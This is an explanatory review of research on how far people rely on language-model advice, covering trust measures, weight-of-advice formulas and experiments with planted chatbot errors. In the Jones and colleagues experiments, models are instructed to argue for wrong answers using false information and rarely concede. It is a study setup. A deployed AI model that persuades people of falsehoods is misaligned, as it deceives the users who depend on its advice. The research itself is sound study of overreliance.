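# Do people trust advice from language models too much or too little?

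## What counts as trusting advice too much or too little?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on enormous amounts of text, that produces answers in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about symptoms, contracts, homework and quarrels at home. Studies of how people respond to the answers have produced results that seem to conflict. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was secretly set to get some of them wrong. People who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people identical medical advice, which they rated less reliable when it was attributed to an AI chatbot than to a human physician.

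The puzzle solvers seem to trust advice too much, and the readers of medical advice too little. But Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers, while Reis and colleagues mostly recorded ratings, and how people rate an advisor may not predict well what they do with its advice.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how reliable or credible an advisor seems, or how willing they would be to follow it. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far a person's final answer or action follows the advice.

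Surveys measure how much people say they trust language models. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63 and 70 percent of respondents reported at least some trust in them on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, and 38 percent did so on personal relationships. These answers don't show how people use the advice, since some who report trust may check every claim before acting on it, and some sceptics may paste the chatbot's answer straight into an email. Records of real conversations show what users type next but little of what they believe or later decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

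Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured both whether people said they would follow a model's advice and whether they did. Students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In a questionnaire at the end, they rated their likelihood of following the model's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet in the fifth conversation, the model had still persuaded 61 percent of them to accept its answer.

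Not all of that 61 percent reflects too much trust. The student had felt unsure about the fifth question, and unsure people change their minds easily; Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of switching by chance at about 40 percent. The model was also right in about half of these last conversations, so following it was not always a mistake. Even so, students followed the model more than their low ratings of it would suggest.

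*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between trust and use in interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still used it a great deal. One student, who thought AI was terrible at maths, said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is. A plausible reason for the gap is that these students trusted whoever seemed to know the subject, but turned to whatever was available and would not embarrass them.

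*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons to rely on a system without trusting it much, including saving time and reducing workload. Trust still matters. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who scored higher on a scale of trust in AI followed the faulty chatbot more often. But because people can follow advice from an advisor they don't think well of, a low trust rating is not proof that they will ignore the advice, nor is a high follow rate proof of trust.

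### Too much compared with what?

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong output or by handing over a decision that the user should have kept. In their example, a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole, despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Underreliance means ignoring accurate recommendations or avoiding the system altogether, and so losing the benefit.

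For open-ended tasks, where answers can't be marked right or wrong, they suggest judging reliance by outcomes. A user who relies on the model and misses the goal has overrelied. A user who doesn't rely on the model and misses the goal has underrelied, but only if relying on it would have succeeded. The test for overreliance has no such condition, so a user who relies on the model and fails counts as overreliant even if they would also have failed without it.

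It is cleaner to define both errors by their effect on the result. Overreliance is following advice when the person would have done better not to, and underreliance is ignoring, overriding or never seeking advice that would have improved the result. The matching attitudes are overtrust and undertrust. By this definition, the same act can be overreliance for one person and not for another. Suppose a pharmacist and a customer both accept a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose. The pharmacist, who would have got it right alone, has overrelied, but the customer has not, because the customer's own guess would have been equally bad. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to know what each person would have answered without the advice.

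### The judge-advisor design

Psychologists were measuring how much advice changes people's answers long before chatbots existed. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant (the "judge") first estimates something alone, such as the distance between two cities. The experimenter records this answer and then shows the judge an advisor's estimate. The judge gives a final answer and is sometimes paid for accuracy. The experimenter can then compare the two answers to see how far the advice moved the judge.

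For numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the judge first says 100, the advisor says 160, and the judge settles on 130, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it completely.

The weight measures how far a judge moves toward the advice, regardless of whether the move makes the answer more accurate. In this example, the weight is 0.5 whatever the true answer is. If the true answer was 150, the judge reduced an error of 50 to 20, and adopting the advice outright would have reduced it to 10. If the true answer was 90, the judge increased an error of 10 to 40. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway or from one in which half the people adopted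 the advice and half ignored it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the formula then divides by zero.

### People discount advice from other people too

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), which means that people moved on average 39 percent of the way from their own first answer towards the advice. Psychologists call this tendency to stay closer to one's own answer egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but usually see only a number from the advisor.

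A common benchmark is to give advice a weight of 0.5, meaning that people move halfway from their own estimate to the advisor's, because averaging two independent and about equally good estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. A better advisor deserves more weight. By that standard, people generally give advice too little weight, whoever it comes from. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. With a neutral description, the weight was 0.35 on questions with one correct answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of services.

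Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with low weights apparently underrepresented in the literature, so the true average may be lower than 0.39. The figure is still the right baseline to start from, although a few of the advisors in the pooled studies were algorithms rather than humans. People give strangers' estimates much the same weight, so an experimenter who finds that they give a chatbot's estimate a weight of 0.4 has not shown that they distrust AI. A claim about AI in particular needs a comparison group that receives the same advice from a human.

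### Measures for right-or-wrong answers

Many experiments with AI use questions with a fixed set of options, so people can't move partway toward the advice. The simplest measure for these questions is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice. It overstates reliance, often by a lot. Suppose a person answers 100 two-option questions without looking at the advice and gets 70 right, while the model gets 80 right. If their mistakes are independent, the two will still agree on about 62 questions: 56 that both get right and 6 that both get wrong.

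The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times a person switched to the system's answer, divided by the number of initial disagreements. It is zero for the person who never looked at the advice. But it leaves out cases where someone was about to change a correct answer and kept it because the model agreed. It also includes switches by people who were guessing and would have changed their answer on a second try anyway. Jones and colleagues corrected for guessing with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected rate of switching by chance therefore falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone completely certain.

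Neither fraction reflects whether the advice was right. To account for that, researchers need the follow rate (how often the final answer agrees with the advice) and the override rate (how often it doesn't), calculated separately for right and wrong advice. A person's discrimination is their follow rate for right advice minus their follow rate for wrong advice. Someone who follows right advice 90 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent of the time relies on advice heavily but discriminates by only 10 points. Someone who follows right advice 60 percent of the time and wrong advice 20 percent of the time relies on it much less but discriminates by 40 points.

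Researchers also disagree about which trials should count as errors of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and set out the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each of which can be right or wrong. Ten of the experiments judged people by whether they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final answer. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

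| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | appropriate |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
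| right | wrong | right | appropriate | appropriate |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The top row, in which the person and the advice were both wrong and the person stayed wrong, is the hardest to compare across studies. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) counts this as overreliance, while *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's, so their overreliance rates are not directly comparable. Experimenters who use the right-hand column usually report both how often people switched when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong.

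All of this depends on having a first answer, given before the person sees the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected one. Outside the laboratory, people often ask the chatbot before they have formed a view. To copy that habit, an experimenter has to skip the first answer and compare people who have the advice with a separate group who work alone. That comparison shows the average effect of the advice, but not which individuals it changed.

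### From forecasting algorithms to chatbots

Before chatbots, the machine advisor in such experiments was usually a statistical model that produced a forecast or an estimate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, then asked all participants whether to tie their pay to its future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their judge-advisor experiments, participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The effect was smaller among professional forecasters and when people had to choose between the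 algorithm's estimate and their own.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest, because the studies tested different situations. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm err and had to choose one forecaster, while Logg's had typically seen no track record and only had to adjust an estimate. Both terms compare how people treat advice from a machine and from a human, so neither shows whether people trust the machine too much or too little. If people underweight human advice, they can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it less than it deserves.

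Unlike those forecasting models, a chatbot gives reasons for its answers, which could change the results. The reasons are fluent whether or not they are sound. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues took a question that each of 420 students had answered correctly and with high confidence (95 percent on average), and had the model argue for the wrong answer. A one-line message naming that answer persuaded 17 percent of the students, while a conversation persuaded 42 percent. The model was instructed to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot is not, so the 42 percent figure doesn't estimate what happens in daily use. Still, the gap suggests that an argument persuades many more people than a bare answer does.

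Users can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions. In principle this should help them, since its explanations may contradict each other or include something the user knows to be false. But the chatbot may instead persuade the user to drop an objection. A model that forecasts airline traffic builds up a track record on that subject, whereas the same chatbot will advise on tax, a rash and a wedding speech, and a good answer on one is little evidence that it will answer well on the others. In research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, people struggled to apply what they had learned about a model's successes and failures in one domain to another.

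The older measures fit this kind of advice poorly, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. Influence may build up over many turns, with no single moment when the user accepts or rejects the advice. An answer may be partly right, and personal or moral questions may have no correct answer to score against. They suggest adding measures such as comparing a user's draft with the final text, or checking days or weeks later whether the user reached the goal. Even a choice between two options can be hard to score. If a user agrees with the model's argument for option A and then chooses B, it is not obvious whether the user relied on the model.

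## How often do people follow a chatbot's wrong answers?

The clearest evidence of overreliance comes from questions with a known correct answer, where researchers can arrange or predict when the model will be wrong. Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers in a chatbot that people could use or ignore. Jones and colleagues had a model argue for wrong answers several times in a row to see whether people would notice. A third team chose a question that a model tended to get wrong on its own. All three measured how often people follow a wrong answer. How often people are misled in ordinary use also depends on how often chatbots are wrong, which these experiments did not measure.

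### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that psychologists use to tell quick thinking from careful thinking. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which anyone can check in a few seconds without special knowledge. Shaw and Nave used seven such puzzles, reworded so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

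In Study 1, 359 people worked through the puzzles in cubicles at a university laboratory. Of these, 121 had no AI, and the other 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer to the puzzle on the screen or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases. It behaved like an ordinary chatbot on every other subject.

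According to Shaw in the Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), participants knew they could use ChatGPT however they liked, or not at all, but didn't know that its accuracy had anything to do with the experiment. They could check any answer with a little arithmetic.

People opened the chat on 54.4 percent of the puzzles where it would give the right answer and 52.8 percent of those where it would give the wrong one. Once they had consulted it, they relied on it heavily, following right answers 92.7 percent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time, a difference of only about 13 points.

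People solved fewer puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong than with no chatbot. Those without AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0 percent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, counting the puzzles on which they never opened it.

The follow rate of 79.8 percent overstates the harm. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to give unaided, and Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, so the rate includes some people who would have given that answer anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better guide. It was 14.3 points across all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, although people opened the chat on only 53 percent of them. If an unopened chat window makes no difference, the whole drop comes from that 53 percent, where it amounts to about 27 points. By this rough estimate, people who opened the chat gave a wrong answer instead of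 a correct one on about 27 of every 100 puzzles because of the chatbot. That is about a third of the times they followed it, and the rest of those times they would probably have been wrong without it.

At the end, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. They had some reason to be more confident, since they were about 5 points more accurate overall than people working alone, even with the wrong advice included. But their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave more faulty answers, so it was a poor guide to how well they had done.

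### Following wrong answers in a hurry

Study 2 tested the effect of time pressure. All 485 participants, most of them online, had access to the chatbot on every puzzle except one. About half had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent.

The deadline did not measurably increase how often people followed wrong answers. People who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3 percent of its wrong answers with the deadline and 74.6 percent without it. They followed 67.4 percent of its right answers with the deadline and 80.3 percent without it, but the deadline's effects on right and wrong advice did not differ reliably. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as incorrect, so some people may have read good advice but run out of time to enter it.

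The deadline did change how much people's results depended on the chatbot being right. Under time pressure, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. People who used it at most once solved 34.0 percent. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so these groups may differ in other ways. Still, whether the chatbot was right was set at random and hidden from users, and it changed the results of those who used it at least twice by almost 60 percentage points.

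Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from all their experiments, including a third experiment with payment and feedback. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time and overrode it with the correct answer 19.7 percent of the time. In the remaining 7.1 percent of cases, they rejected its answer but gave another wrong one. Under time pressure, people successfully corrected the chatbot in only 6.2 percent of these trials.

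Shaw and Nave call the most common outcome "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data don't quite establish that scrutiny was minimal, because they inferred surrender from the person's final answer. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

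Some people were much more likely than others to follow the errors. Those who scored higher on trust in AI opened the chat more often and accepted more of its wrong answers. Those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers. In Study 1, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 75% lower odds of following a wrong answer. People who liked effortful thinking more, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, opened the chat less often and, in the pooled data, were more likely to correct its errors.

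The optional chat window is reasonably similar to how people use chatbots at a desk. The puzzles are less typical, because they were designed to trap people and an ordinary chatbot would not get half of them wrong. Participants knew the chatbot as ChatGPT, so they had good reason to expect more accurate answers.

### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones and colleagues tested how people respond when a chatbot repeatedly gives wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For one question, they had to imagine the Earth shrunk to the size of a billiard ball and say which of the two would be smoother. In the first experiment, students got 49 percent right, no better than guessing.

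Each student then discussed five of these questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered each question again afterwards. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. A "helpful" advisor argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, a "mixed" one in two of them and an "unhelpful" one in none. Each type of advisor argued for the student's first answer in two of these conversations and against it in the other two. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the student's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

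The instructions called the chatbot "an advisor" and did not mention AI. They warned that it "may not always be correct" and asked students to think critically. The consent form said the study involved some deception. Students could not look anything up, so they could check a claim only by reasoning it through or questioning the advisor. They earned nothing extra for correct answers.

The table gives the share of people the advisor persuaded in the fifth conversation. A dash means the experiment had no such advisor.

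| Experiment | Average confidence in first answer | Correct answer shown after each conversation? | Helpful advisor | Mixed advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | 90% | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 90% | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

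In Experiment 3, the advisor was wrong in every fifth conversation. In the other experiments it was right about half the time, so their rows mix good and bad advice.

In Experiment 1, the 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, and they learned from it. When the unhelpful advisor disagreed with them, the share it persuaded fell from 56 percent in the first conversation to 35 percent in the fourth. That share rose to 61 percent in the fifth, where students felt unsure of their first answer.

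Students were more likely to accept a wrong answer from an advisor with a good record. When an advisor that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96 percent of students. Across all three groups, the last conversation raised students' average confidence in their answers from 21 to 76 percent, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. Conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

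Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The advisor's record no longer mattered, and an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

These students did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt confident about, the unhelpful advisor persuaded them in 53 percent of disagreements and the helpful one in 83 percent. Afterwards, they also rated the unhelpful advisor as wrong more often. But they did not carry this doubt over to the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer to a particular question, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

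### Talking people out of correct answers

In Experiments 1 and 2, students may have been too easy to persuade on the last question because they were unsure about it. In Experiment 3, the advisor always used the last conversation to try to talk the student out of a correct answer that the student felt almost certain of. The researchers randomly chose which students would see the correct answers along the way.

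Among students who talked with the advisor and saw the answers, the helpful advisor persuaded 67 percent and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Among those who talked with it but didn't see the answers, the helpful advisor persuaded 38 percent and the unhelpful one 48 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. That 48 percent gave up a correct answer they were very confident in, even though their advisor had been wrong in every previous conversation.

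Seeing the correct answers protected students from the unhelpful advisor. They followed its wrong answers at a rate of 21 percent, which was not reliably above the 3 percent expected from random switching. But students who had seen the helpful advisor confirmed right four times were more likely to accept its first error than students who had received the same good advice without seeing the correct answers. People can learn from feedback how accurate an advisor has been, though this does not protect them from an error that breaks the pattern.

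The pattern was the same, but at lower levels, when students got a hint with no argument from what they knew was an experimental AI assistant. Among students given feedback, a hint persuaded 25 percent of them after four correct hints and 6 percent after four wrong ones. Students may therefore have learned how reliable the advisor was as they would with any other signal, without coming to trust it through conversation.

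### Language models against human advisors

Experiment 4 used both people and GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, as advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and had some of them use the same messaging interface to try to persuade others to choose assigned answers. GPT-5 did the same task with other participants. The people receiving advice did not know in advance whether their advisor was a person, and they saw the correct answers afterwards.

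Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83 percent of the time and with human advisors 65 percent of the time. The model was already ahead in the first conversation, before any advisor had a track record. When advisor and participant disagreed in that conversation, the model persuaded 83 percent of participants and human advisors persuaded 50 percent. About half of the people advised by the model were assigned to it because no human partner was available within three minutes, but excluding them did not change the result.

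Human advisors were especially bad at arguing for wrong answers. In the fifth conversation, they persuaded 33 percent of people when their assigned answer was wrong and 65 percent when it was right. The model persuaded 63 percent with a wrong answer and 78 percent with a right one. Human advisors did worst when defending a false answer they had rejected at the start, perhaps because it is hard to argue well for something you think is false.

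The model also wrote messages about four times as long as those of human advisors, and it used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for humans. Even when defending a correct answer, humans made false statements, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity", in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the model.

The human advisors in this study came from the same pool as the people they advised, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. The study therefore didn't test how people choose between a chatbot and an expert such as a doctor. What the advisors wrote seems to have mattered more than whether people thought they were AIs. Afterwards, 94 percent of those who had talked with the model correctly guessed that it was an AI, and 53 percent of those who had talked with a person wrongly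 guessed the same. People who took their human advisor for an AI were about as likely to agree with the advice as those who did not.

Chatting back and forth with a model is a natural way to get advice, but the instructions to persuade probably made these models less likely than usual to concede. Across the four experiments, they gave up a false position in only 8 percent of the conversations in which they had to defend one, and GPT-5 never did. An ordinary chatbot that had given a wrong answer by mistake might well back down when a user objected.

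### Choosing a car with the wrong measurements

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, used a more everyday task and planted no errors. They asked 90 online workers to imagine running an urban delivery service and to choose between two SUVs five times. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some workers looked up the measurements with a search engine that returned ordinary links, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which answered in sentences.

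On the first four decisions, people using the language model were correct 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people using ordinary search, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, people using the model took 1.6 minutes per decision, while those using ordinary search took 3.4 minutes.

The fifth choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers had found that GPT-3.5 tended to report the car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with the seats down. Among people using the model, 47 percent chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of those using ordinary search.

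The search records show that 27 of the 51 people using the model received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. None of them repeated or refined the query to check the answer. The other 24 received right answers and chose the right vehicle. They seem to have avoided the error mostly by asking differently. Among people who made a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question word for word, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it in their own words. All 11 people who made four or more queries got accurate measurements.

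In this study, people followed the model's wrong answers 100 percent of the time. More of this counts as overreliance than in Shaw and Nave's study, because almost everyone who used ordinary search found the right vehicle, so most of the people the model misled could probably have found it too.

Participants knew that they were using "an experimental AI-generated search tool" and had seen a short tutorial on how it worked. They could make up to ten queries per choice, so they could at least check an answer by asking the tool again. But the tool gave no sources, and several participants complained about this. Even so, people rated it as reliable as ordinary search, and they rated the experience of using it higher, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

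People do use chatbots to compare products, and they might encounter a mistake like confusing two measurements of a car's boot. But the gap comes from one question, which the researchers picked because the model got it wrong, and from a model available in spring 2023. Newer models may not make this error. The experiment is better evidence of how little people check an answer that looks complete.

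### Why people missed the errors

Except for the bare hints, the wrong answers in these experiments came with reasons. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation whether it was right or wrong. The car-search tool was instructed to show its work, so it could give a tidy calculation based on the wrong figure for cargo space. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat a chatbot's fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less closely.

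Most participants also had no way of learning that they had been misled. Shaw and Nave gave participants no feedback in Studies 1 and 2. In Study 3, participants earned money for correct answers and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected more of the wrong advice but still followed most of it. Outside the laboratory, Jones and colleagues note, feedback often comes late or not at all. For example, someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may never find out how the alternative would have gone.

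Finally, many participants were unsure of the answer at first. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which a model's record could be separated from whether it was currently right, and compared how persuasive models were when arguing for true and false answers. Among people who were 50 percent confident in their first answer, true answers were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones. At 90 percent confidence, the gap was about 17 points. But confidence did not reliably protect people, because 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

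Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but were persuaded just as easily. Those with a greater need for cognition were harder to persuade, which fits Shaw and Nave's finding. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

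## When is following a wrong answer a mistake, and when a reasonable bet?

People have to decide whether to follow an answer before they know whether it is wrong, so a sensible decision can turn out badly. A common definition, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, counts any acceptance of a wrong output as overreliance. By that definition, everyone who followed a wrong answer in the experiments above overrelied, even if their decision was sensible.

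Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, name two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the particular advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following it was the better policy, given how well the person and the AI could be expected to do.

A person who follows every wrong answer from a model may still be making the best bet available. Suppose a person working alone gets 70 percent of two-option questions right, a model gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions in every 100, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If the person can't tell which 27, the best policy is to follow the model every time. This means accepting all of the model's wrong answers, but it raises the person's score from 70 percent to 90.

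Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, studied this kind of bet in a laboratory game, using simple computerised advisors rather than language models. Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar. In one version, the jar held seven green balls and three blue ones. Each advisor was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time, so advice was right 75 percent of the time overall. When a new advisor recommended blue, the best guess was blue, even though it would be wrong about 44 percent of the time.

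Participants were right to follow the advisor's first recommendation of blue, but for the next ball they did better to guess green whatever it recommended. A perfect advisor recommends blue on only 30 percent of draws and a defective one on 50 percent, so the first recommendation of blue lowered the chance that the advisor was perfect from 50 to 38 percent. About half of the participants did not revise their opinion of the advisor at all.

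### The best weight on advice

For numerical estimates, a little algebra gives the right amount of reliance. Suppose that neither the person's estimate nor the advice tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final answer is a mixture of the two errors, and its variance (the average squared error) is

variance of final error = (1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × advice error variance

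Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which happens when (1 − w) × own error variance equals w × advice error variance. Solving for w gives

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + advice error variance)

Suppose the errors in a person's estimates have a standard deviation of 30, and those in the advisor's have one of 10. The variances are 900 and 100, so the best weight to give the advice is 900/1,000, or 0.9. A person who moves halfway, with a weight of 0.5, has a typical error of about 15.8, compared with 9.5 at the best weight. At 0.39, the average weight that Bailey and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, the typical error is 18.7. All of these are lower than the person's 30 without advice, but a weight of 0.5 is still underreliance. Adopting the advice completely is slightly too much, but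 it raises the typical error only from 9.5 to 10.

If the person's error is instead 10 and the advisor's is 30, the best weight for the advice is 0.1. A weight of 0.5 again produces an error of 15.8, but now the person would have done better to ignore the advice. An experimenter who knows only that people gave a chatbot's estimate a weight of 0.5 can't tell whether they trusted it too much or too little.

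The formula assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and the advice is unbiased. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that combining opinions helps most when their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors in the first example had a correlation of one third, the best weight on the advice would rise from 0.9 to 1, because the person's own estimate would add nothing useful. If the errors were uncorrelated but the advisor's estimates were 30 too high on average, the best weight would fall from 0.9 to about 0.47, assuming the person didn't know about the bias and so couldn't subtract it.

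### Study 1 with a more accurate chatbot

The same reasoning applies to Shaw and Nave's Study 1, in which the chatbot was right about half the time. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, for an average of about 51 percent. People without it solved 45.8 percent.

If people behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, they would solve (31.5 + 39.5 × q)% of the puzzles, where q is the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right. The table compares this with never using the chatbot and with always asking it and adopting its answer.

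| Chatbot is right | Behaving as in Study 1 | Never using it | Always adopting its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41% | 46% | 25% |
| 50% | 51% | 46% | 50% |
| 75% | 61% | 46% | 75% |
| 95% | 69% | 46% | 95% |
| 99% | 71% | 46% | 99% |

If a chatbot were right less than about 36 percent of the time, people who behaved like this would do worse than people working alone, which is overreliance on any definition. If it were right more than about 52 percent of the time, they would do better to adopt every answer. At 95 percent, they would score 26 points lower than if they adopted every answer, so the same behavior would look like underreliance.

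Most of that shortfall comes from people not asking the chatbot. People in Study 1 missed 29 percent of the puzzles where the chatbot was right. About 25 of those 29 percentage points came from puzzles where they never opened the chat, and only 4 from puzzles where they read the right answer and gave a different one.

These projections assume that people would open the chat and follow its advice at the same rates however accurate it was. That is plausible for a short session without feedback, like Study 1, but over several months people would probably notice that a chatbot was nearly always right and use it more. They also assume that the errors would fall on puzzles at random, that they would be as tempting as the planted ones, and that every mistake is equally serious.

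A person who adopts every answer from a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time could do better by also doing the arithmetic. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the error rate. Finding one error takes two checks on average if the chatbot is right half the time, and 20 if it is right 95 percent of the time.

Following ChatGPT was a reasonable bet for anyone who expected it to be right nearly all the time on short puzzles. The bet failed because the experimenters had made wrong answers more likely. Shaw and Nave accept that such deference is "not inherently irrational" and can even be optimal when the system is statistically better. The students Jones and colleagues tested have less of an excuse. Some had seen their advisor get all of the first four questions wrong. Each question had only two options, so they had good reason to choose the other answer on the fifth.

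### Scoring the two errors separately

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores for cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice, and a low score indicates underreliance. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice, and a low score indicates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 100 percent on both, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect. If all of its errors were like that, they note, people would do best to follow either their own judgment or the AI's advice, whichever is better on average.

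Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a verdict from a text classifier. Among those shown the verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance 71.9 percent. The researchers concluded that this group relied on the classifier far too little but was good at recognising wrong advice.

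The second conclusion doesn't follow. A self-reliance of 71.9 percent means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, and they switched to right advice 29.6 percent of the time. Someone who switched at random in three out of ten disagreements would get almost the same scores. When self-reliance and the rate of switching to right advice add up to about 100 percent, as they do here, people are resisting advice without telling good from bad.

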